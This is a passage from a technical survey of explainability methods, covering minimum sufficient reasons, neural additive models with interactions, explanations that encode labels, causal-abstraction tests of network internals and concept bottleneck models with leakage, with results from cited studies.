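Even an accurate formula of this kind doesn't give a sufficient reason. It describes what happens when masks replace words, so it doesn't cover replacement by other words. It also has errors, and an error that barely affects R² can still change the decision on a particular text.

The random masks used to measure R² keep about half of the words in a text, while a short explanation keeps only a few. For a text of 100 words, the chance that a random mask keeps ten words or fewer is less than one in 10¹⁶. A formula could therefore have an R² close to 1 and still be wrong about every explanation that short. Thies and colleagues choose the number of words each mask keeps uniformly, which gives short explanations much more weight.

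The formulas can still help in choosing which words to try. Butler and colleagues use theirs to find the words whose removal should change the output most, and a similar search could find a few candidate words to keep. Calling the language model once, with masks in place of everything else, would then show whether those words preserve the decision.

Interactions can also help explain an error. Kang and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" in 92.1% of trials. SPEX found that "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley" together pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model was answering the familiar puzzle instead of the one in the prompt.

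### Sentences and passages as features

Using units larger than tokens makes n much smaller. If a language model answers a question from ten retrieved passages, the passages have only 1,024 subsets. With masking, 1,024 model calls are enough to find the smallest subset that preserves the answer, without assuming anything about how the passages interact.

Grouping tokens into passages reduces n but increases q, as with blocks of pixels. It makes only the masked version of the check fast to compute. A check that allows any replacement is no easier than before, because a passage of 200 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values.

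An explanation in sentences can be informative when each sentence states a separate fact. In one example from Kang and colleagues, a question came with 128 sentences, and people had marked three as necessary for the answer. The same three formed the strongest three-sentence interaction that SPEX found. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions how much such comparisons reveal, because the human annotations are a plain list, while SPEX describes how parts of the input interact. It also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

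Units larger than tokens hide which part of the text matters. If an explanation consists of the sentence "The plot is thin, but the acting never fails to impress", a reader can't tell whether the classifier accounted for the negation or relied only on the word "impress". If the explanation is a whole passage, a reader can't tell whether the classifier used the relevant fact or a misleading sentence next to it.

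Searching for the important passages first, and then for the important words within them, can miss the shortest explanation. Suppose passage A contains the answer in twelve words, while passages B and C together contain it in four. The smallest set of passages containing the answer is A alone, so a search that continues only within A finds the twelve words and never considers the four in B and C.

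## Additive models with many features

The methods for language models in the previous section assume that few groups of words interact. A developer can instead build a classifier in which no features interact, which makes it feasible to find a minimum sufficient reason even with thousands of features.

The simplest example is the perceptron from the first section, whose shortest explanations are easy to find. But it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, so it can't express, for instance, that middle-aged applicants repay more often than both younger and older ones. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, replaced each weight with a small neural network that reads a single feature. The score of an input x is

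score(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where β is a constant and fᵢ is the network for feature i. The classifier answers yes if the score is at least 0. Developers can plot each fᵢ as a curve, which is the main reason people consider these models interpretable.

*Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, 2022) introduces a more compact kind of additive model that handles about 10,000 features, or a million if most of them are 0 in any given input.

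### Ranking features by how much they can lower the score

Suppose an additive model with β = 1 approves a loan with a score of 10. The table shows what each feature contributes for this applicant, the least it could contribute at any other value, and the difference, which we call the feature's drop.

| Feature | Contribution now | Lowest contribution | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | −4 | 9 |
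| Debts | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Savings | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Years in current job | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Size of the loan | −1 | −3 | 2 |

Each network takes a different feature as input, so all the free features can reach their lowest contributions at once. A set of held features is therefore sufficient exactly when the drops of the free features add up to at most 10.

We start with the smallest drops to free as many features as possible. Freeing loan size, years in job and savings lowers the score by 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, which leaves a score of 1. Freeing debts as well would lower it to −5, so income and debts are a minimum sufficient reason.

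This works because of an exchange argument. If a sufficient reason holds one feature and frees another with a larger drop, swapping the two gives a sufficient reason of the same size. Repeating the swap gives the set of features with the largest drops. So only one candidate of each size needs to be checked, or n + 1 in total instead of 2ⁿ.

By contrast, a single pass that tries income first frees it, which uses up 9 of the margin, and then cannot free any other feature. The remaining four features form a subset-minimal reason twice as long as the shortest one.

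### Finding the drops

The remaining work is to find the lowest contribution of each feature. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, worked out how hard this makes the search for a minimum sufficient reason:

| Classifier | Few values per feature | Real-valued features |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, with smooth piecewise cubic curves | polynomial time | polynomial time |
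| Additive, with neural networks | polynomial time | coNP-hard |
| Ordinary neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

When a feature has few values, a program can find the lowest output by trying each one. For cubic curves, it can calculate the lowest point directly. Finding a neural network's lowest output is harder, even with a single real-valued input, because the network can extract the input's binary digits and use them as the variables of a logical formula. The task can then be as hard as solving the formula.

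Finding a minimum sufficient reason is still easier for a neural additive model than for an ordinary network. A computer that could solve any NP problem instantly could find one in polynomial time for the additive model, but probably not for the ordinary network.

The ranking doesn't help with the looser guarantee that most completions keep the decision. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz prove that counting those completions is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even when each feature has few possible values. Counting them becomes feasible if the model's numbers are rounded coarsely enough.

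### Explanations with few verifier queries

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) turns the ranking into an algorithm for real-valued features. For each small network, a verifier first finds a range that contains the network's lowest output. Further queries halve these ranges until the possible drops of different features no longer overlap, which settles the features' order. About three queries per feature were often enough.

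A binary search then finds the shortest sufficient candidate in the ranking. It takes about log₂ n queries on the whole model (five for n = 30, 14 for n = 10,000), whereas the single pass takes n. The total still grows at least in proportion to n, because ranking the features takes at least one query for each. But the ranking queries involve only tiny one-input networks and can run in parallel.

The table compares this algorithm with the single pass on three datasets. The values are averages over 50 inputs. Free features could move by up to 0.5 on a normalized scale, or 0.01 for the breast cancer data.

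| Dataset | n | Features kept, minimum | Features kept, single pass | Features kept, single pass by sensitivity | Seconds, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 4.0 | 16.6 | 16.3 | 36 / 635 / 637 |
| Credit | 20 | 3.8 | 12.4 | 3.8 | 133 / 474 / 408 |
| FICO home equity loans | 23 | 5.6 | 15.6 | 9.5 | 318 / 146 / 250 |

The new algorithm was slower than both single passes on the FICO data. On the credit data, a good order already gave explanations close to the minimum. The breast cancer comparison probably exaggerates the difference in explanation length. The single pass took longer on average than the stated limit of 600 seconds, so many of those runs presumably stopped with features still untested.

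Bassan and colleagues also replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples of each curve, which is roughly what a person sees in a plot. This took 5 to 7 seconds, but only 31% of the resulting explanations for the credit data and 25% for the FICO data were sufficient. Sampling can miss a sharp dip between two neighboring points.

### Small groups of interacting features

An additive model can't learn the "never fails to impress" example from the previous section, because the effect of each word depends on the other. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which each small network can take a group of features as input. It states that finding a minimum sufficient reason for these models is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even if the groups have constant size. The written proof has a gap, because it requires one condition of constant length to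 involve every feature, which would limit n to a constant. The result is still correct, and a different construction proves it for groups of three.

We set some of a formula's on-off switches, and an opponent sets the rest. The formula is true if at least one of its conditions holds, and each condition involves at most three switches. Deciding whether we can set our switches so that the formula is true whatever the opponent does is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The classifier built from this formula has two features for each of our switches, "on" and "off", and one for each of the opponent's. Every feature is 1 in the instance. The score starts at −½, gains 1 for each condition that holds, and loses a large amount for each of our switches whose two features are both 0.

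If the instance gets a no, no setting of the switches wins. Otherwise, a sufficient reason must contain at least one feature for each switch. A reason with no more features than there are switches therefore contains exactly one for each, and so defines a setting of the switches. These features are sufficient exactly when that setting wins.

### Merging overlapping groups

Ranking fails here because two networks may share a feature. Suppose one network takes a and b as input, and another takes b and c. At the instance, they output −2 and 3, for a score of 1. If b changes, they output 3 and −2, so the score is still 1 and b can be free. But their lowest outputs add up to −4, which is impossible because each requires a different value of b.

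Refaeli and colleagues solve this by merging groups that share a feature. They draw a line between two features whenever some network takes both as input, and put all features connected by a path of lines into one merged group. Merged groups have no features in common, so their drops can be added.

For each merged group, the method uses a verifier to bound the drop for every subset of features that might be free. Each group has at most 2ˢ such subsets, where s is the size of the largest group. An optimization program then chooses one subset from each group to free as many features as possible while ensuring that the drops don't exceed the score.

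With 1,000 yes-or-no features in groups of four, there are 250 groups with 16 subsets each, so the method computes 4,000 drops, compared with about 10³⁰¹ subsets of the full feature set. Once the drops are known, a program can easily combine the groups by adding one at a time and recording the smallest total drop for each number of free features. For fixed q, the problem is therefore FPT in s, however large n is.

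A group can't have more than n features, so s is small whenever n is. Exhaustive search therefore works for every classifier with twenty yes-or-no features, because the exponential running time comes from interactions between features, and n limits how many can interact.

Merging can also make the number of subsets to consider exponential in n again. Suppose the networks read features 1 and 2, features 2 and 3, features 3 and 4, and so on. Each network reads only two features, but the merged group contains all n, so the method has to consider 2ⁿ subsets. For a chain, this is partly a weakness of the method, because when each feature has few values, a program can check whether a set is sufficient by working along the chain from one end to the other.

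Models in ordinary use may well have large merged groups. InterpretML, a package for training additive models, includes 0.9 pairs per feature by default. If the pairs were random, about 73% of the features in a large model would end up in one group. According to the InterpretML documentation, 3.5 pairs per feature is a good average for classification and 25 to 50 for regression, though the latter is usually too many to interpret. If no group has more than s features, the model can have at most (s − 1)/2 pairs per feature. So a model with 3.5 pairs per feature must have a group of at least eight features, and one with 25 must have a group of at least 51. To keep s small, a developer has to restrict the pairs during training.

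### Tests with small groups

Refaeli and colleagues did this using pairs for nine datasets with 8 to 30 features. Free numerical features could move by up to 0.1 on a normalized scale. The table shows four of the datasets. For the single pass, it shows results from whichever of two orders gave shorter explanations.

| Dataset | n | Features kept, minimum | Features kept, single pass | Seconds, minimum | Seconds, single pass |
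|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 50 | 10 |
| COMPAS recidivism data | 13 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 40 | 168 |
| German Credit | 20 | 6.3 | 11.0 | 216 | 1,620 |
| FICO home equity loans | 22 | 4.6 | 12.1 | 710 | 2,991 |

In a test on bike rentals, explanations took longer as the largest merged group grew, even though n stayed at 12. They took four minutes on average with groups of up to four features and 15 minutes with groups of up to five. With groups of up to six, only 32% of the explanations finished within an hour.

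If a model includes every pair of features, merging always produces a single group. For such models, Refaeli and colleagues use a stricter condition, under which a shared feature can take a different value in each network. Any set that meets this condition is also sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary. In the example with a, b and c, b would have to stay in the set. On the COMPAS data, this method kept 6.6 features on average, compared with 5.2 for the single pass, but took 26 seconds instead of 30 minutes.

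For one patient whom the model classified as free of heart disease, the stricter method found an explanation with five features, all categorical: chest-pain type, resting ECG, chest pain during exercise, the slope of one section of the ECG, and thalassemia status. A single pass kept eight features. Numerical features such as maximum heart rate were easier to leave out because they could vary only slightly. When they could take any value in the range of the training data, the average explanation grew from 3.8 to 8.0 of the 13 features.

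### The price in accuracy

These tests all use tables of records, where a single column often carries useful information by itself. Agarwal and colleagues found neural additive models more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees on such data, and about as accurate as other additive models. Refaeli and colleagues measured what interactions add:

| Dataset | No interactions | Pairs in small groups | All pairs |
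|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 86.2% | 87.8% | 88.9% |
| COMPAS recidivism data | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.4% |
| Heart disease | 85.3% | 85.3% | 85.3% |

The differences are small, and the heart disease test had only 61 patients. Bassan and colleagues explained models without interactions that reached 97.4% on breast cancer, 94.9% on credit and 69.0% on the FICO data. The credit figure is puzzling, because Refaeli and colleagues report 72.5% for a more flexible model on what appears to be the same dataset of 1,000 applicants.

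Additive models suit pixels much less well, because the brightness of one pixel is weak evidence of what a photograph shows and the same object can appear anywhere in the image. Adding a term for every pair of features quickly requires too much computation, since 10,000 features have about 50 million pairs. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, make training with pairs feasible on data with many features by having the model select features as it learns. A large n can therefore make a model hard to train even when it doesn't make its decisions hard to explain.

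One can also start from an ordinary network, detect its strongest interactions and train an additive model with only those. Refaeli and colleagues tried this on two medical datasets and got merged groups of at most four features. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% for diabetes and from 86.9% to 83.6% for heart disease. The explanations are provably correct for the additive model, but not for the original network, which makes a different decision for some patients.

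## A single feature that already contains the answer

An additive model keeps the original features and restricts how the classifier combines them. Another way to make explanations easy to find is to keep the classifier unchanged and describe its inputs with a few newly computed features. The definition of a feature allows one of these to be the classifier's own decision.

Suppose the lender adds a field called "verdict" to the loan application and lets the classifier fill it in. Fixing this field at "refused" fixes the decision, so the field is a sufficient reason by itself. An applicant who missed a payment and had no guarantor used to get an explanation with those two features. A search for the smallest explanation now returns only the verdict field, which is one feature instead of two but just restates the decision. No explanation needs the other twenty fields, so the lender can drop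 them from the feature vocabulary, which leaves n = 1 and a decision table with two rows.

The classifier still reads all twenty answers. But it does so while filling in the field, and that work doesn't count towards n.

### The coarsest description that preserves every decision

A redescription preserves a classifier's decisions if some rule can recover every decision from the new description alone. Simas proves that this is possible exactly when the redescription never gives the same description to two inputs with different decisions. If two such inputs share a description, any rule gives both the same answer and is wrong about one of them. Otherwise, the rule can take any input that fits the description and return the classifier's decision on it.

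For example, Simas describes a controller with two yes-or-no hazard sensors. It brakes when the readings are 00, steers at 01, and continues at 10 and 11. The first sensor alone cannot determine the decision, because it reads 0 for both 00 and 01. The two sensors together determine every decision, but they separate 10 from 11, although the controller continues in both cases. Merging those two leaves three descriptions, one each for braking, steering and continuing. Merging any further would combine different decisions, so the coarsest redescription that preserves the decisions is the decision itself, possibly with its values renamed.

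The same is true of every classifier. One yes-or-no feature is enough for two classes, and ten are enough for a photo classifier with 1,000 classes, because ten such features have 1,024 combinations. A search for the smallest vocabulary that preserves all decisions will therefore end with a list of the decisions, unless it has to meet another condition. Simas's search for the smallest set of image blocks avoided this because it could only keep or delete existing blocks.

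### Splitting the verdict between two features

An auditor would notice a field called "verdict", but a lender can hide the same information in two harmless-looking fields, the serial number and the batch number. Suppose a program reads the twenty answers and reaches a verdict v, which is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Let r be 1 if the application's serial number is odd and 0 if it is even, and assume that r is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is independent of v. The program puts the application in batch r XOR v, which is 1 if exactly one of r and v is 1, and doesn't record v itself.

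| Verdict v | Serial number odd, r | Batch, r XOR v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Refused applications are equally likely to be in either batch, and so are approved ones, so the batch alone gives no information about the verdict. The serial number alone gives none either. But together they determine the verdict, because v is 1 exactly when r and the batch differ. The minimum sufficient reason for a refusal might now be "the serial number is odd and the application is in batch 1".

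An auditor who compares each field with the decisions will find no connection. An additive model trained on the two fields would learn nothing either, for the same reason it can't learn "never fails to impress". The lender can spread the verdict over n fields by filling n − 1 of them with independent coin flips and the last with a combination of all the flips and v. Any n − 1 of these fields carry no information about the verdict. With ten fields, an auditor could test every set of up to nine and still find no connection.

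### Explanations that give away the decision by their choice of features

The choice of features can also reveal the predicted class, even if the features' values are irrelevant. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues found this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) for methods that train two networks together. A selector network receives the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor network classifies the input from those features alone. Training rewards accurate predictions and selections with few features.

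The selector and predictor networks can do well by using the choice of pixel as a code for the class. The selector classifies the image, then picks, say, the top-left pixel for a "0" and the pixel next to it for a "1". The predictor can then infer the class from the pixel's position alone. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best selections under this kind of training contain at most one feature. In practice, the L2X method came close to this, with 96.0% accuracy on MNIST digits from a single pixel per image.

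To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs where they hide each feature with probability one half. Which features are hidden then doesn't depend on the class, so the evaluator can't learn a code. They also developed REAL-X, which trains its predictor in the same way. The table shows how well each method's own predictor and EVAL-X identify the digit from the selected pixels.

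| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is about what guessing would achieve. A proper sufficiency check would also have rejected L2X's explanations, because fixing one background pixel doesn't determine the label when the other pixels can vary. The problem comes from using a second model's accuracy in place of that check.

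*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition: an explanation encodes if knowing which features the method selected gives information about the label beyond what the values of those features give. One of its examples uses three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. Suppose a method shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Someone who knows only the value of a can predict the label with 70% accuracy, the average of 90% and 50%. Someone who also knows that the method chose to show a can infer that c is 1 and predict the label with 90% accuracy, so the explanation encodes c without showing it.

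Medical data may contain features like c. Jethani and colleagues mention troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan may be the best guide to the patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. An explanation that shows only the relevant image leaves out the troponin result that made it relevant.

Puli and colleagues also show that EVAL-X can fail to detect encoding. Its highest possible score always goes to an explanation that doesn't encode, but when explanations have to be short, one that encodes can score above one that doesn't. Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty measures how much information the choice of features carries about the label once the values of those features are known, and it is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode.

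The test images for both scores each contain a coloured patch and two animals. The colour of the patch determines whether the label, "dog" or "cat", depends on the top animal or the bottom one. Higher scores are better, and random guessing scores −0.69.

| What the explanation shows | Encodes | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that decides the label | no | −0.34 | −0.38 |
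| Always the bottom animal | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that decides the label | yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Only STRIPE-X puts the explanation that hides the colour in last place. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch per image, it produced this explanation for the whole dataset, even though Jethani and colleagues had designed REAL-X to avoid encoding.

Language models can also give encoding explanations. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge invented reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. Each review ended with a sentence either confirming the adjectives or instructing the reader to swap them. They also asked the model to list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the final sentence, which was needed to identify that adjective.

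These tests depend on trained models, so they can be wrong, and people can game them. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film-review classifications that use only the text and the predicted label. With ten tokens each, these explanations reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, above the cutoff for detecting encoding.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

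New features can also come from inside a network. Researchers translate its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, into named variables and then claim the network follows an algorithm that uses those variables.

The usual test swaps a variable's value between two texts. Suppose a text names Juana and then Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". A candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Researchers run the network on this text and on another in which the giver is named first. They translate both sets of activations into variables, copy the variable's value from the other text into this one, translate the result back into activations and let the network finish. If the network uses this variable, it should now answer "Kristi".

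Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the translation can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
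- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated translation can therefore determine the input from them, run the algorithm on it and store the result as the value of a variable. When it translates back after a swap, it produces activations that make the network give the required answer. The translation computes the answer itself, like the lender's program that filled in the verdict field.

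Sutter and colleagues also tried this in practice, using neural networks as translations for Pythia language models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task with the names, but they still passed every swap test. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. However, the translations failed on names that weren't in their training data, so testing on unfamiliar inputs can expose some empty matches.

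The match between an algorithm and a network may not be unique, even when researchers use the neurons as they are. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They compared it with two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, while the other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

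### Allowing only linear translations

The natural reply is to restrict the translations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of translations. One could allow only linear translations, in which each variable is a weighted sum of activations, because these are too simple to recognize every input and look up an answer. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear translations came close to a perfect match only for a fully trained Pythia model, and during training the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task.

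This restriction assumes that networks store each variable along a direction in their activations. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence for this from language models that process sentiment, arithmetic and grammar, among other things. The assumption is also plausible because the next layer can easily read such a variable. But researchers have found small networks that store sequences in a nonlinear way, in which the size of the activations encodes a symbol's position. A linear translation would miss such variables. Sutter and colleagues recommend the restriction only when researchers have reason to believe the assumption holds for the variables they are looking for.

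The restriction also doesn't exclude a feature that already contains the classifier's decision. In most networks, the score for each class is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. For two classes, the difference between the scores is therefore a linear feature that determines every decision.

Linear translations can also create false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". The model also records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but doesn't use this to choose the verb. A linear translation can still make gender appear to control the choice.

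For example, let g be −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and let the verb be plural exactly when another activation, s, is positive. Both subjects are singular, so s is −1 for both. We translate the pair (g, s) into (g, u), where u = s + 2g, so u is −3 for the man and 1 for the woman. If we copy the woman's u into the sentence about the man and leave g at −1, translating back gives s = u − 2g = 3, and the model writes "the man are". The model never uses gender to choose the verb, even though the swap test suggests that u carries gender and controls the verb.

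Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in real models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature that seemed to record whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Changing it changed the sum by ten, as expected. But when they removed the two-dimensional part of the activations that contained it, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't rely on the feature, because other parts of the model may have compensated. They also proved that, under stricter assumptions, parasite features can arise even when translations are restricted further, to rotations.

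### Four conditions for a small vocabulary

A small vocabulary has to meet at least four conditions to keep its meaning.

**The features determine the decision.** This fails if the hazard controller's vocabulary contains only the first sensor, because the description "first sensor 0" then covers one situation in which the controller brakes and another in which it steers. Even the full description leaves the decision open, so no set of features in this vocabulary is a sufficient reason for either action.

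**The features' values must carry no information about the decision beyond what their names describe.** This condition excludes the serial number and the batch, which determine the decision only because a program hid it in them. The condition has to hold for all features together, because each of these two would pass if tested alone. Networks trained to recognize named concepts can violate the condition by accident, a fault known as leakage.

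**A person can tell a feature's value from the input.** A field called "verdict" meets the two conditions above, because it determines the decision and contains what its name says. It fails this one, because nobody can tell the classifier's verdict from an application form without running the classifier. With handwritten digits, a person can see that an image shows a 3, but that is the true label, which differs from the classifier's verdict whenever the classifier is wrong.

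Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, similarly require an explanation to use language that its audience understands. Geiger and colleagues add that a part of a system can represent a property only if it could also misrepresent that property. People who can check for themselves whether a photograph shows stripes can discover that a feature called "has stripes" is sometimes wrong.

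The four conditions preserve the meaning of the features, but they can't guarantee that an explanation is informative. For example, a perfect digit classifier would still allow the explanation "3 because it shows a 3", which meets all four conditions.

**The guarantee covers inputs as well as the layers after the features.** Researchers often divide a network into an encoder, which turns an input into internal activations, and a head, which turns those activations into a decision. In the man and woman example, changing u changes the verb, so an explanation based on u may be correct for the head. But replacing "man" with "woman" in the sentence leaves the verb singular, because no sentence with a singular subject produces the activations created by changing u. The explanation would therefore be wrong if read as a statement about sentences.

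This last condition can bring back much of the computation that using a small number of features was supposed to avoid. With thirty features, a search through the head's decisions may take only minutes, but a guarantee about photographs also depends on how the encoder computes those features from 50,176 pixels.

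## Image classifiers described by named concepts

A photograph of a bird has tens of thousands of pixels, but a birdwatcher can describe the bird with a few dozen attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. A concept bottleneck model similarly uses an encoder to predict the values of a fixed list of named concepts from the pixels, and a head to make the decision from those values alone. The concepts can then serve as the features in an explanation.

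*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named these models and tested them on two tasks. In the first, the model identifies a bird as one of 200 species from 112 yes-or-no concepts. In the second, it grades arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale from ten concepts that radiologists also grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Similar models existed as early as 2009, according to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), but people had to label the concepts in every training image.

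### Ten concepts for a knee, 112 for a bird

If each of the ten knee concepts has four grades, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible descriptions, as many as there are ways to fill in the loan application. The table method can therefore find a minimum sufficient reason for the head's decision in about a second. Koh and colleagues' network predicts the grades as real numbers, so it would have to round them first, as the aircraft controller did with its inputs.

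The 112 bird concepts have 2¹¹² combinations, or about 5 × 10³³, which would take more than 10²⁰ years to evaluate. But the bird model's head is a single linear layer, which scores each species with a weighted sum of the concepts. To check a set of held concepts against one rival species, we give every free concept the value that helps the rival most. Doing this for all 199 rivals takes about 22,000 additions, so a single pass over the concepts quickly finds a subset-minimal reason.

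A minimum reason can still be hard to find. With two classes, ranking the concepts by their drops is enough, as in an additive model. With 200 classes, each rival class has its own ranking. Suppose that, against one rival, every concept in some group has a drop of 1, all other concepts have a drop of 0, and the margin is one less than the size of the group. A sufficient reason must then include at least one concept from that group. If every rival has such a group, finding the smallest reason is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard.

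Koh and colleagues trained their models in three ways. In independent training, they trained the head on the true concept values. In sequential training, they trained the encoder first and then trained the head on the encoder's predictions. In joint training, they trained both at once. The table shows the results for birds.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
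| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 17.5% | – |

On the knee X-rays, all three versions were at least as accurate as an ordinary network.

### Leakage

The encoder usually outputs a number for each concept, such as a probability, instead of a yes or no. Suppose two species both have black wings, and the encoder gives "has black wings" a value of 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. A reader sees the same concept for both, but the head can use the difference to tell the species apart. This is leakage, because the value carries information about the decision that isn't in the concept's name.

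Joint training makes leakage more likely because it adjusts the encoder to improve the head's predictions. Leakage may account for part of the jointly trained model's advantage in identifying species.

Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used tools that show which parts of an image influence a prediction, and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. A model can thus predict "has black wings" accurately without using the part of the image that shows them. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that a head can extract information about other concepts or the final label from continuous concept values.

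Leakage makes sufficient reasons misleading. If holding the score for "has black wings" at 0.91 guarantees the decision, the true reason is that exact score, and another bird with equally black wings may get a different label.

Rounding every concept to yes or no leaves less room for hidden information, but doesn't eliminate that information if the encoder and head are trained together. Eight yes-or-no values have 256 combinations, so eight misused concepts would be enough to encode any of the 200 species. Independent training avoids such codes because the head learns only from true concept values. On birds, its error rate was about four percentage points higher than that of joint training.

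### Accuracy with random concepts

Newer models don't need hand-labelled concepts. Many rely on CLIP, a network that places images and captions in the same space of activations, so that a picture of a striped cat is near the words "a striped cat". A language model can propose the concepts, and CLIP can estimate how well each one fits an image.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, showed that high accuracy is weak evidence that such concepts mean anything. They considered a network with d activations and replaced its n concepts with n random ones, each of which is a weighted sum of the activations with random weights. They then asked how well a linear head on the random concepts can imitate any linear head on the original activations. Their theorem says that the average squared error E of the best imitation satisfies

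- E ≤ λ × (1 − n/d) × ‖w‖² if n is less than d, and
- E = 0 if n is at least d.

Here, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights of the head to be imitated, and λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction.

The second case follows from solving linear equations. Suppose two activations, z₁ and z₂, give two random concepts, c₁ = z₁ + 2z₂ and c₂ = 3z₁ − z₂. Then z₁ = (c₁ + 2c₂)/7 and z₂ = (3c₁ − c₂)/7, so a linear head can recover both activations exactly. Naming the concepts "has stripes" and "has a long beak" would not change the accuracy. When the number of concepts n is smaller than the number of activations d, the head can reproduce only part of the original weights, and on average this part contains a share n/d of their squared length.

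Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class. The table shows accuracies at an NEC of 5. LF-CBM is an earlier model without hand-labelled concepts. VLG-CBM, their own model, uses an object detector to look for each proposed concept in the training images and discards those it never finds, which may include "loud music".

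| Images and underlying network | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The limit of five separates trained concepts from random ones in most rows, but in the last row random concepts beat LF-CBM by 15 points, so a low NEC doesn't rule out leakage. Each species can use its own five of the 512 random concepts, which apparently leaves enough choice to find useful combinations.

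Higher limits make comparisons less informative because random concepts score higher. Random concepts reach 62.0% on ImageNet with ResNet-50 when averaged over limits from 5 to 30, compared with 41.5% at a limit of 5. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) nevertheless uses a limit of about 30 for its main comparison.

An NEC of 5 also doesn't mean that five concepts are a sufficient reason, because the head compares the scores of all classes, and each class can depend on different concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a model that still uses 253 concepts for birds and 2,343 for ImageNet at an NEC of 5, so a search for a sufficient reason has to choose from all of them.

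Listing the five most important concepts of a larger model is even less reliable. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of LF-CBM's decisions changed, as did 81% and 98% of the decisions of two other models. Only 0.12% changed for VLG-CBM, which was trained with the five-weight limit.

### Measuring and reducing leakage

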